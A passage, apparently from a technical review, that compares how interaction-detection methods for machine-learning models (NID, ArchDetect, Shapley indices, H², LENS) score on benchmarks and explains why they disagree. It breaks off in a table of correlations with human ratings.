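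On inputs from 0 to 1, every true pair in F5 except (6,7) has a part that looks like a product, and (6,7) doesn't interact on that range. Changing the range could therefore make a detector that scored poorly score well, even with the same formula and method.

In the rerun, NID's average rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and its score on F9 from 0.83 to 0.97, although the detector, the functions and the layer sizes were the same. PID beat NID by only 0.006 on average when both ran on the same networks. Using differently trained networks therefore changed the average score more than switching detectors did.

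Liu and colleagues' figures for the other four methods match the 2017 figures to the last digit. Even the spread of Additive Groves' results over repeated trials is the same, which new trials would be unlikely to reproduce exactly. Their table is therefore a second test of NID but adds no new evidence about the older methods.

### Functions built from logical ANDs

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect, the detector in their Archipelago method, on functions of 40 features. Every feature has an actual value of 1 and a baseline of −1. An AND term equals 1 if all its features take the required values and −1 otherwise. The four functions consist of main effects for all 40 features plus the following interactions:

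- **Products:** every pair among features 1 to 10, and every pair that joins one of features 11 to 20 to one of features 21 to 30.
- **Both present:** an AND that requires features 1 to 20 to be present, and another that requires features 11 to 30 to be present.
- **One absent:** an AND that requires features 1 to 20 to be absent, and another that requires features 11 to 30 to be present.
- **Mixed:** an AND that requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent, and another that requires features 11 to 30 to be present.

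| AUC | Products | Both present | One absent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Two-way ANOVA beats NID on the products, the reverse of their order on F1 to F10. On the AND functions, every rival scores close to 0.5, the score of a random ranking. Tsang and colleagues attribute this to the rivals not being designed for the contexts in which these interactions appear. That can't fully explain the score of the Shapley interaction index, which averages over every context.

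### What the exact Shapley index would score

Write $s_i=1$ if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. An AND that requires 20 features to be present is then

$$-1+2\,s_1s_2\cdots s_{20}.$$

The only interaction term in its Möbius transform is the one for all 20 features, with $m(T)=2$. The formula for the index divides this by $|T|-|S|+1$, where $|S|=2$ for a pair. Every pair inside the AND therefore scores

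$$\frac{2}{20-2+1}=\frac{2}{19}\approx0.105,$$

and every pair outside it scores 0. In the function with both ANDs present, pairs that belong to both score 4/19. A pair inside the AND of absent features also scores 2/19, because its second-order difference is 2 when the other 18 features are absent and 0 otherwise. In the mixed function, the pair (1,2) scores 1, while (1,3) and (2,3) score −1. If one ranks pairs by absolute value, the exact index has an AUC of 1.0 on all three functions, the same as ArchDetect.

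The published scores of about 0.5 must therefore come from how Tsang and colleagues estimated the index. With 40 features, an exact calculation would take $2^{40}$ predictions, about a trillion, so they would have had to sample contexts unless they used the formula. They don't report how they did this, and say in their appendix only that earlier methods use random contexts.

The published AUCs for all three functions are what we would expect if a coin flip decided whether each feature was present. A pair in a large AND interacts in only one of the $2^{18}=262{,}144$ settings of the other 18 features, and coin flips will almost certainly miss that setting. Every pair in the AND then gets an estimate of zero and ties with the false pairs, so the AUC is 0.50. In the mixed function, coin flips would reveal the three pairs in the small AND but none of the 190 in the large one, so the AUC would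 be $(3+190\times\tfrac12)/193=0.51$.

The index's own weights give every context size the same total weight, so the crucial setting has a probability of 1/19. If 50 contexts per pair were drawn according to those weights, about 93% of the pairs inside one AND would get a non-zero estimate, and the AUC would be about 0.97. The low scores are therefore consistent with sampling that used the wrong weights, although only the code could confirm this.

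The Shapley-Taylor index's scores match what a single random ordering of the features would give. In the function with one AND of absent features, one ordering reveals 19 pairs from that AND and one from the other AND. That is 20 of the 335 true pairs, for an AUC of 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the function with both ANDs present and about 0.51 for the mixed one. More orderings would have raised all three scores.

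NID and two-way ANOVA have a different problem because they need data. If each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, an AND of 20 features is true in about one row in a million. A training set of ordinary size would contain no such row, so the AND would be constant in the data and nothing there would lead a network to learn it. NID's score would then reflect the training data, not its ability to detect an interaction from the weights. Integrated Hessians needs derivatives, which an AND defined as a jump between two values doesn't provide.

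ArchDetect succeeds because it checks the two contexts in which these interactions appear, with all other features present or all absent. Tsang and colleagues state that they chose the functions to suit those contexts. The result reverses for $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$, the earlier example in which ArchDetect scores four of the six true pairs zero. Its AUC there is $(2+4\times\tfrac12)/6=0.67$, while the exact Shapley index, ranked by absolute value, has an AUC of 1.0.

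### Twelve functions in 2026

Gao and Sun compared rankings on twelve functions: F1 to F10, a standard Friedman benchmark function, and another smooth function. They used 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions for each. They ran some detectors on the same fitted models as their own method, LENS. For the others, they used reference implementations and didn't state the model.

| Detector | Model | Recall at 15 | Average precision |
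|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| SHAP interaction values | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| $H^2$ | XGBoost | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| LENS | Neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Neural network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Neural network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Not stated | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Not stated | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | Not stated | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | Not stated | 0.56 | 0.49 |
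| hstats | Not stated | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Iterative random forests | Not stated | 0.44 | 0.22 |

TreeSHAP-IQ efficiently computes Shapley interactions for tree ensembles, and the hstats software package computes Friedman's statistics. Iterative random forests search for features that often occur together on decision-tree paths.

Comparisons within one set of fitted models are the most reliable. On XGBoost, LENS and SHAP interaction values perform almost equally well, and both do much better than $H^2$, which is hurt by dividing by the total variation. On the network, LENS and Integrated Hessians perform equally well, and NID does much worse. Comparing Integrated Hessians with Archipelago is less reliable because the two may have run on different models, and the model can affect the score. For example, LENS's recall was 0.07 higher on the network than on XGBoost.

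Even within this one test, the ranking of the detectors depends on the measure. Archipelago has higher recall than SHAP-IQ (0.77 to 0.72) but lower average precision (0.63 to 0.71). It puts more true pairs in the top 15 but tends to rank them lower.

The gap between TreeSHAP-IQ at 0.87 and SHAP-IQ at 0.72 may be another effect of sampling. SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley interactions from a limited number of predictions, whereas TreeSHAP-IQ computes them from the structure of the trees. If both computed the same index on similar models, most of the gap would be estimation error. With 30 features, an exact calculation for an arbitrary model takes over a billion predictions for each input, so a sampled index's ranking can depend on how many predictions the tester allows.

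### Other differences between the tests

NID scored 0.92 in 2017 and 0.67 in 2026, but the first number is an AUC and the second is recall at 15. A detector can have both scores at once. Suppose a function of 30 features has ten true pairs among its 435 candidates, and a detector ranks seven of them 1st to 7th and the other three 48th to 50th. Its recall at 15 is 0.70. Each of the last three pairs has 40 false pairs above it, so the AUC is $1-120/4250=0.97$.

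Recall also counts the weak labelled pairs in F1 to F10. A detector whose top 15 included every pair stronger than 2% of the function's spread, but none of the weaker labelled pairs, would average a recall of only 0.66 on these ten functions. NID's 0.67 could therefore mean that it found nearly all the strong pairs or that it missed many of them. Results for strong pairs alone would show which, but Gao and Sun report them only for methods that return a list.

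The networks differed too. In 2017, NID was applied to ReLU networks trained with an L1 penalty, which removes useless connections. In 2026 it was applied to a softplus network, the kind that Integrated Hessians needs, and Gao and Sun mention no such penalty. Part of NID's justification still holds for softplus, because its slope never exceeds 1, so a unit's influence is still an upper limit on its effect. Leaving out the penalty would do more harm than changing the activation function. Liu and colleagues found that NID was sensitive to the strength of the penalty but not to the number and size of the layers.

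Omitting a penalty does more harm when there are irrelevant features, because each one adds useless weights to every first-layer unit. F1 to F10 have ten inputs in the 2017 test and 30 in the version Gao and Sun use.

Some detectors explain single predictions, so ranking pairs for the whole model requires choosing how to combine scores from many inputs. For $x_1x_2$ with independent features, the signed Shapley scores under marginal sampling average zero over the data, so the true pair would rank no higher than an irrelevant one. If both features are uniform from 0 to 1, the absolute values average 1/16, which clearly separates the pair from irrelevant ones.

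ArchDetect squares its scores, so they can't cancel, but it also divides by the distances from the baseline, which can inflate a score when those distances are small. For $x_1x_2$, the score is 1 at every input. An irrelevant pair in a fitted tree ensemble can score much higher. If both features are 0.01 from their baselines and a small step in the trees produces a second-order difference of 0.001, the score is $(0.001/0.0001)^2=100$. A few such inputs can dominate an average. Setting both distances to 1, as Tsang and colleagues do for text and images, prevents this. Their test on the AND functions avoided the problem because it used only one input and one baseline. Gao and Sun don't describe how they combined the scores of Archipelago, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap.

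The type of model affects how well a detector performs, even if everything else stays the same. In Oh's experiments, $H^2$ failed on a neural network but ranked perfectly on a random forest, so a test that used only random forests would not have revealed the failure.

### Detectors tested by their own developers

NID, PID, ArchDetect and LENS each came first, or tied for first, in their own developers' tests. Researchers tend to publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so this is unsurprising even if every test was careful. First place in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a detector will come first elsewhere. For example, ArchDetect had a perfect score in its developers' test but a recall of 0.77 in a test run by others.

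Developers can get this result without treating rival methods unfairly. They know which settings their own method needs, and they naturally choose functions that show the weakness they set out to fix. For a rival method, they may use default settings or a sample too small for the function, as the Shapley scores on the AND functions suggest.

Competitors don't always report lower scores for a detector than its developers do. Liu and colleagues, who were promoting PID, obtained a higher average for NID than its own developers had. NID's worst scores came from the 2020 test, which two of its developers helped to run. In the LENS test, Gao and Sun report that SHAP interaction values and Integrated Hessians came within 0.02 of their own method on both measures. That is a reason to trust those results, since they do little to promote LENS as a ranking method.

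Jumelet and Zuidema's 2023 comparison on formal languages is useful because they were not promoting their own detector. They also found no stable ranking. On strings that begin with two identical symbols, Integrated Hessians scored far above Archipelago when the baselines came from well-formed strings, but far below it when they came from corrupted ones.

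## Finding out why two detectors disagree

Jumelet and Zuidema reversed the order of two detectors just by changing the baseline. Two detectors can disagree without a bug in either program, because each computes its own summary of the model for every pair of features, and a pair can score high on one summary and zero on another. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) similarly argues that judging a ranking of single features by importance requires examining the principles built into the score as well as the model. For pairs, the causes of disagreement are easiest to see in functions small enough to work out by hand.

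### A point, a path or a region

The function $\max(x_1+x_2-1,\,0)$, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1, is zero below the line $x_1+x_2=1$ and rises steadily above it. The two features interact, but the size of the interaction depends on where a detector evaluates the function.

| Score for the pair (1,2) | Where it looks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian entry | almost any single point | 0 |
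| Second-order difference, from (0,0) to (1,1) | the four corners | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, from (0,0) to (1,1) | the diagonal path | 0.17 |
| Friedman's $H^2$ | the whole square | 0.20 |
| Mean squared derivative, softplus with $\beta=10$ | the whole square | 1.5 |
| Mean squared derivative, softplus with $\beta=100$ | the whole square | 16.5 |

As in any ReLU network, the Hessian is zero away from the kink. For a smooth function, the difference between the corners equals the mixed derivative integrated over the square. Here all of that derivative lies on the kink, which a randomly chosen point never hits. The diagonal path crosses the kink, so Integrated Hessians detects the interaction once softplus rounds it off. As $\beta$ grows, its score approaches $\tfrac14\ln 2$, about 0.17.

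To get $H^2$, one needs the variances. The function has a variance of 1/18. Given $x_1$, its average is $x_1^2/2$, which has a variance of 1/45, and the same holds for $x_2$. The interaction accounts for the rest:

$$\frac1{18}-\frac2{45}=\frac1{90},\qquad H^2=\frac{1/90}{1/18}=\frac15.$$

The last two rows of the table differ only in $\beta$. Squaring exaggerates the height of the bump that softplus puts at the kink, so the score grows without limit as $\beta$ increases.

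These differences can change a ranking. If the model also contains $0.5x_3x_4$, the Hessian entry for (3,4) is 0.5 everywhere, so a Hessian detector ranks (3,4) first. The second-order difference between opposite corners is 1 for (1,2) and 0.5 for (3,4), so a detector that uses it ranks (1,2) first. The Hessian is the right score for learning how the model responds to tiny changes around one input, while the corner difference is right for learning what happens when both features go from absent to present.

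### Signed and squared averages

Two detectors that examine the same contexts can disagree because one squares the results before averaging. An example is the function $x_1x_2x_3$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. For an input of (1,1,1) and a baseline of (−1,−1,−1), the second-order difference of the pair (1,2) is 4 when the third feature has its input value and −4 when it has its baseline value.

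The Shapley interaction index gives the two contexts equal weight, so its score is zero. ArchDetect, the detector of Tsang and colleagues, divides each difference by the product of the two distances from the baseline, which is 4, and squares the result. This gives 1 in both contexts, so the average is 1. The mean squared derivative is also 1. The pair's partial dependence is zero everywhere, and so is its interaction energy. $H^2$ is then zero divided by zero, and in a fitted model, where tiny errors replace the zeros, it could take any value between 0 and 1.

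The Shapley index's value of zero depends on this baseline. Under marginal sampling, which replaces absent features with values from the data, the average prediction is zero unless all three features are present. The index is then ½ or −½ at each input. Averaging the signed values over the data gives zero again, but averaging their absolute values gives ½.

Squaring sometimes makes the ranking worse, because it also stops errors from cancelling. Suppose a true pair has a second-order difference of 0.08 in every context, and an irregularity in the fitted model gives a false pair a difference of 0.1 in half the contexts and −0.1 in the rest. The signed averages are 0.08 for the true pair and 0 for the false pair, which ranks them correctly, but the mean squares are 0.0064 and 0.01, which ranks the false pair higher.

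### Dividing by the total variation

$H^2$ depends only on how large a pair's main effects are relative to its interaction. If $M$ is the main-effect energy in the pair's partial dependence table and $\Delta$ the interaction energy, then

$$H^2=\frac{\Delta}{M+\Delta}=\frac{1}{1+M/\Delta}.$$

Gao and Sun derive from this that if pair $u$ has a stronger interaction than pair $v$, $H^2$ reverses their order exactly when $M_u/\Delta_u$ is greater than $M_v/\Delta_v$. In the earlier example of $10x_1+x_1x_2+\varepsilon x_3x_4$, this ratio is 100 for the true pair and 0 for the spurious one, so their $H^2$ scores are 1/101 and 1.

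To see how often this happens in trained models, Gao and Sun computed both scores in 96 XGBoost runs, which gave 353,744 comparisons between a true and a false pair. The interaction energy ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of them, but $H^2$ reversed 7.5% of these correct comparisons. In the reversed cases, the median ratio of main effects to interaction was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one.

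A reversal rate of 7.5% is enough to push a true pair out of the top 15. With 30 features, the test function F4 has 425 false pairs, so a true pair ranked below 7.5% of them has about 32 false pairs ahead of it. In one run on F4, the ten true pairs had the ten highest interaction energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by $H^2$. The other ten places went to pairs of irrelevant features, whose energies were four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair.

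Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, may have run into the same problem. They computed the statistic for a boosted tree model on 5% of their data, and at least two false pairs scored 1. The sample still had 100,000 rows, so its size is unlikely to explain these scores. They more likely came from dividing one tiny number by another.

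A comparison in *REPID* shows several scores diverging on the same kind of model. Herbinger and colleagues fitted a correctly specified linear model to

$$x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_1x_3+x_1x_2x_3,$$

with features between −1 and 1. They measured how strongly $x_2$ interacts with each other feature, using $H^2$, an index based on SHAP interaction values, and Greenwell's index, which measures how much the partial dependence on one feature varies as the other changes. On average, all three gave $x_1$ and $x_3$ the same score, as they should.

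The researchers then reduced the main effect of $x_1$ to a tenth and left every interaction unchanged. For independent features, this raises the exact $H^2$ of (1,2) from 0.14 to 0.25, while (2,3) stays at 0.14. Greenwell's index fell and the SHAP index did not change. In another version of the test, they restored the main effect and raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to about 0.9. This lowered $H^2$ for the pair, raised the SHAP index and left Greenwell's index unchanged. $H^2$ fell because $x_1+x_2$ varies more when the two features rise and fall together, which makes the denominator larger.

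### Sharing out higher-order interactions

Two indices can divide a higher-order interaction differently even without normalisation. The next table shows the score of each pair of features in an AND that outputs 1 if all its features are present and 0 otherwise. Pairs are the largest sets scored.

| Features in the AND | Shapley interaction index | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
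| 4 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The gap matters when a model also contains ordinary pairs. Suppose the model is the three-feature AND plus $0.4x_4x_5$. All three indices give (4,5) a score of 0.4, but the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap rank it below the pairs in the AND, while Shapley-Taylor ranks it above them. The model doesn't determine which ranking is right, because no pair in the AND has any effect without the third feature.

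### Equal scores for OR and AND

Conversely, one index can give the same score to two quite different kinds of behaviour. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh) compares an OR of two features when both are on with an AND when the first is on and the second is off. In the data used to replace absent features, each feature is on half the time. The table shows the average prediction when the listed features keep their actual values.

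| | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Second-order difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| AND, first on, second off | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the OR, either feature is enough, so each makes the other redundant. In the AND, the second feature blocks the first. The interaction score can't distinguish these cases, but the second feature's own effect can, because keeping only that feature raises the prediction from 0.75 to 1 in the OR and lowers it from 0.25 to 0 in the AND.

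Oh tested this on trained models. Labels based only on a feature's own score and the interaction score never distinguished redundant features from blocked ones. When the rule also used the sign of the partner's own effect, labels based on the Shapley interaction index were right for 99% of redundant features and 75% of blocked ones.

The tie also depends on how the detector treats absent features. If the fixed baseline has both features off, the second-order difference is $1-1-1+0=-1$ for the OR and $0-0-0+0=0$ for the AND. A detector that uses this baseline would give different scores from Oh's in both cases, even though every calculation is correct.

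### What replaces an absent feature

The choice of baseline can decide whether an interaction appears at all. For $\max(x_1+x_2-1,0)$ and an input of (1,1), a baseline of (0,0) gives a second-order difference of 1. A baseline of (0.5,0.5), the average of the data, gives

$$1-0.5-0.5+0=0,$$

because the function is linear between those four points. Marginal sampling gives $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac16=\tfrac16$. All three are standard choices, and a user who leaves the setting at its default may not know which one a program uses.

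Conditional sampling draws absent features from their distribution given the present ones, so the score also reflects correlations in the data. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal account of disagreement around this distinction. Once two explanations have the same purpose (for example, both explain one prediction, or both score pairs), they can differ only in how they replace absent features or in how much of the higher-order effects they count.

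Their example is

$$3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4,$$

where $x_1$ has a mean of zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normally distributed around the value of $x_3$. The effect of $x_1$ by itself, averaged over $x_2$, is zero, but with $x_2$ known it is $3x_1x_2$. Two methods that differ in this respect will disagree about $x_1$. They will agree if one examines only the inputs with $x_2=1$, where both effects are $3x_1$. The disagreement about $x_4$ has another cause. Marginal sampling gives $2x_4$, and conditional sampling adds whatever $x_4$ reveals about $x_3$. This second disagreement disappears among inputs with the same $x_3$.

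Splitting the data this way also helps explain why detectors disagree about a pair. Among inputs with $x_3=1$, for example, $x_1x_2x_3$ equals $x_1x_2$, and partial dependence detects the interaction that it misses over the full data. If two scores disagree over the full data but agree within each group, averaging over the third feature caused the disagreement.

### Sampling error

A detector that estimates its scores from random samples can also give different results each time it is run on the same model and input. Oh trained a random forest on a function with two interacting pairs, chose ten inputs, and computed the Shapley interaction index ten times for each, drawing 100 new background rows every time. Across repeats, the scores of the true pairs had a standard deviation of 31% of their mean, and the rankings of all 28 pairs had a Kendall correlation of 0.77.

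Kendall's correlation is the share of comparisons that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 28 pairs there are 378 comparisons, so a correlation of 0.77 means that the two rankings put about 43 of them in opposite orders. If two detectors have a correlation of 0.77 on such a model, they agree about as well as this detector agrees with a rerun of itself.

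Here, the only variation came from the sample of background rows, because Oh used every combination of present and absent features. With many features, a detector has to sample the combinations too, which can give very poor results, as it did for the ANDs of 20 features in the ArchDetect test. The algorithm that computes exact SHAP interaction values for tree ensembles gave the same ranking every time.

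### Agreement measured on trained networks

Most tests compare detectors with an answer key rather than with one another. In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, Van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on the same trained networks. The networks, whose connections follow known genes, predict inflammatory bowel disease in 66,280 people from nearly 39,000 genetic variants. The first detector, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), uses the network's weights. The second, PathExplain, is the software for the Expected Hessians of Janizek and colleagues, which average Integrated Hessians over many baselines. The third, Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), changes one input and measures how much the importance scores of the other inputs change.

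The paper reports "high agreement" between the methods, but in its detailed results they agree much less about pairs. On the network with a separate input for each genotype, every one of PathExplain's top 100 pairs contains the variant rs5743293, and 99 of DFIM's top 100 contain rs12946510. The two lists can therefore share at most two pairs, the one joining these variants and DFIM's one remaining pair. NID's top pair on this network contains neither variant, so it cannot be on PathExplain's list.

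Part of the difference comes from how the researchers built the lists. For DFIM, they changed each of the 100 most important variants and kept only its strongest partner, so the resulting pairs are not necessarily the 100 strongest overall. A variant that is the strongest partner of almost all the others will appear in almost every pair.

The methods agree better about single variants. Van Hilten and colleagues ranked the variants in eight ways, six by applying the three detectors to each of two networks and two by using scores from a tree model. Two variants in the gene NOD2 were in the top ten of six rankings, and three other variants were in the top 100 of all eight. But DFIM and PathExplain considered pairs only for the 100 variants with the highest individual importance, so some of the agreement could come from strong main effects rather than interactions.

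On simulated data with one planted interacting pair and no main effects, the three detectors gave similar results when the network predicted well. For networks with a prediction AUC of at least 0.6, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.98 for DFIM, 0.95 for PathExplain and 0.89 for NID. Across all networks that had found any predictive pattern, it was 0.70, 0.68 and 0.63, respectively. So detectors can agree on one strong interaction and still return almost entirely different lists for a network with many weak ones.

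*Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage* reports a related result for six methods that search genetic data for interactions. All six analysed the same simulated dataset, though not the same trained model. Three found the same two of the four true pairs. The kind of interaction a fourth method found depended on whether it adjusted for main effects. With the adjustment, it found the same two pairs in reverse order. Without it, the method found two pairs from a three-way interaction, both containing the variant with a main effect.

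Disagreement among explanations of single features is better documented. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods that score each feature's importance. On a network trained on the COMPAS bail data, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some predictions. On a network that classifies news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

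In that study, the plain gradient agreed consistently with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. Gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed strongly with both. As with interactions, methods agree when they measure similar quantities. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure a slope, while the other two methods multiply slopes by a feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

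These figures don't show whether interaction detectors disagree more than single-feature methods, because choosing 100 pairs out of hundreds of millions leaves far more room for disagreement than choosing 11 words from a text. The practical problem is the same, though. In Krishna and colleagues' interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists had encountered such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

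### An order of checks

A better approach is to remove the differences between two detectors one at a time, starting with the cheapest to check.

1. Make sure that both detectors ran on the same fitted model. Two models with equal accuracy, or even equal predictions, are not good enough.
2. Compare the same output, either log-odds or probabilities, because a model can be additive on one scale and not on the other.
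3. Use the same inputs and the same replacement for absent features.
4. Use the same contexts, and take signs, absolute values or squares at the same stage of the averaging.
5. Remove any normalisation. For $H^2$, this means comparing interaction energies. For ArchDetect, it means setting both distances to 1. SHAP interaction values need doubling to match the Shapley interaction index.
6. Choose a few features and compute both scores exactly.

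Published results often fail the first check. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared single-feature explanations of models that make matching predictions. In 35.4% of the model pairs, the two importance rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The share was above 60% for a text dataset with 856 features and below 20% for a banknote dataset with four.

Interaction lists raise the same difficulty. Gao and Sun cite two earlier studies of a French motor insurance dataset. Each study reported five interacting pairs, but only two pairs were on both lists. Because the studies used different models, nobody can tell from the lists whether the detectors disagreed. The lists might not conflict, since each study may have found a different part of a longer list. LENS, Gao and Sun's own detector, kept all eight reported pairs in at least four of five random splits of the data.

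For the last check, it makes sense to vary only the features in the disputed pairs and a few that may interact with them, and hold all others at their actual values. With ten features and a fixed baseline, one input needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ predictions, one for each combination of present and absent features. Using 100 background rows instead raises this to 102,400. These predictions are enough to compute the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and ArchDetect exactly for those ten features.

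If a detector's exact scores differ clearly from its sampled ones, sampling error was at least part of the problem. If the exact scores of two indices still differ, the same table shows which higher-order interaction causes the difference. In the earlier example of a three-feature AND plus $0.4x_4x_5$, 32 predictions show that the model contains one three-way term of size 1 and one pair term of size 0.4, so Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index differ only in how they divide the three-way term.

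Because the other features are held fixed, the table won't show an interaction that appears only when one of them changes. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation for several inputs.

These checks remove disagreements that come from the model, the output scale, the baseline, the averaging, the normalisation and the sampling, but not disagreements between scores that measure different things. For example, no constant factor converts Integrated Hessians into second-order differences. With a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,1), the Integrated Hessians score is a quarter of the difference for $x_1x_2$ but about a sixth for $\max(x_1+x_2-1,0)$. NID can't be matched to a baseline, because it uses no inputs. It gives a score of 1 to a single unit that computes $\max(x_1+x_2-1,0)$, and the same score to $\max(x_1+x_2-3,0)$, which is zero for all inputs between 0 and 1. The user then has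 to decide which quantity answers their question, and whoever writes a test has to state which one its answer key uses.

### Why agreement is not proof

Two detectors that agree may both miss the same interaction. In the $x_1x_2x_3$ example, LENS and the Shapley interaction index with the baseline that flips every sign both score the pair (1,2) zero, even though the pair interacts under the definition of Sorokina and colleagues. The matching steps can also create such an agreement. If ArchDetect also averaged signed differences, as the fourth check might suggest, it would score the pair zero too. Trying both signed and squared averages is therefore safer than using only one.

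Agreement can also come from how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something to control during training. If methods agree on a network trained this way, it is partly because the training rewarded agreement, so their agreement is not independent evidence that any of them is accurate.

Two detectors may also agree because of the data. If both favour features with large values or strong main effects, they may return similar lists whatever the network has learned. Janizek and colleagues describe a test for this. They computed Integrated Hessians for a trained network, for a network with random weights, and for one trained on randomly shuffled outcomes. The rank correlation between the trained network's scores and those of either randomised network was zero, as it should be for a detector that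 responds to what a network has learned. If two detectors' scores barely change when the network's weights are random, their agreement is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

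## Judging what a passed test says about a real network

Suppose a detector finds every planted pair in a series of test models. A bank then runs it on a network that screens loan applications, and income and age come out at the top of the list. The test results alone don't show that the network combines income and age. That conclusion also requires the network to resemble the test models in four respects:

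- The network's function should contain the same kinds of interactions. A detector that finds products of two features may miss an AND of twenty.
- The inputs should have similar ranges and correlations, and the detector should replace absent features in a similar way.
- The architecture and training should be similar. Neural Interaction Detection (NID), for example, is sensitive to the penalty used in training.
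- "Interaction" should mean the same thing in the answer key and in the bank's question. If the key uses log-odds and the bank cares about probabilities, a detector that passed the test can give the bank the wrong list.

The bank can measure the correlations among its inputs, repeat the synthetic test with its own architecture and training settings, and compare the definitions of interaction on paper. Comparing the synthetic function with the network's function is harder, because the network's function is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

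A detector with constant error rates can return mostly true pairs when there are few features and mostly false pairs when there are many. Suppose it finds 90% of strong pairs and wrongly reports 0.1% of all others. With 50 features and three strong pairs, it returns an average of 2.7 true pairs and 1.2 false ones. With 300 features, there are 44,850 candidate pairs. If three of them are strong, the detector returns about 45 false pairs, which make up 94% of the list.

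### From brackets to English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema tried to extend their results from formal languages to a real language model. They used a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and faulty English sentences. The model's judgements had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct labels.

English has no answer key like the one for brackets, so they used a parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "the cat sat", for example, "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" on "sat". The score was again the Average Relative Rank, which is 1 if every word interacts most strongly with the word it depends on, and about 0.5 for a random ranking. They kept only sentences of up to 14 words so they could compute the Shapley scores exactly.

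The table compares the results with those for Dyck-2, the bracket language. "Separate" draws a replacement for each missing symbol or word at random according to overall frequencies, and "joint" draws all the replacements together. "Padding" replaces them with the marker that fills unused positions in RoBERTa's input.

| Detector | Brackets: zeros | Separate | Joint | English: zeros | Padding | Separate | Joint |
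|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | – | – | 0.58 | 0.52 | – | – |

The bracket results were a poor guide to choosing a baseline for English. Switching from zeros to joint sampling raised the Shapley interaction index's score from 0.56 to 0.92 on brackets but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.70 on English. Group ablation with joint sampling scored 0.94 on brackets but no better than chance on English.

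Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem" for the difficulty of carrying such results over to large models. They say their findings could mean either that the formal-language results don't predict how well a detector works on English, or that they do predict this but RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than expected. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows RoBERTa's true interactions.

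The second explanation is plausible because a network may not need every grammatical link the parser draws, whereas it must contain interactions between the planted pairs of matching brackets to classify every bracket string correctly. To reject "the cats sleeps", for example, a network has to compare "cats" with "sleeps", but it can ignore "the", which the parser links to "cats". The correlation between a sentence's score and RoBERTa's acceptability prediction was only 0.14, which Jumelet and Zuidema take as a sign that the extracted structure only partly drives the network's judgements.

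Scores above 0.5 are also weaker evidence than they seem. In "the cat sat on the mat", four of the five words that depend on another word are next to that word, and the fifth is two places away. A detector that gave neighbouring words high scores would therefore do much better than chance. Comparing each detector with a ranking of word pairs by distance would show how much of its score comes from grammar.

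The type of architecture probably doesn't explain the difference, because small transformers gave results similar to the LSTM's on the formal languages, and RoBERTa is also a transformer. But RoBERTa is far larger and differs in its task, training and inputs, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

### Agreement with human labels

Another way to test a detector on a real network is to compare its scores with people's judgements. In a 2020 paper, Tsang and colleagues did this for Archipelago, using BERT and film-review phrases that people had rated from very negative to very positive. They measured how closely each method's phrase scores matched these ratings, using only the highest and lowest 10% of that method's scores.

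| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute (the scoring step of Archipelago) | 0.84 |
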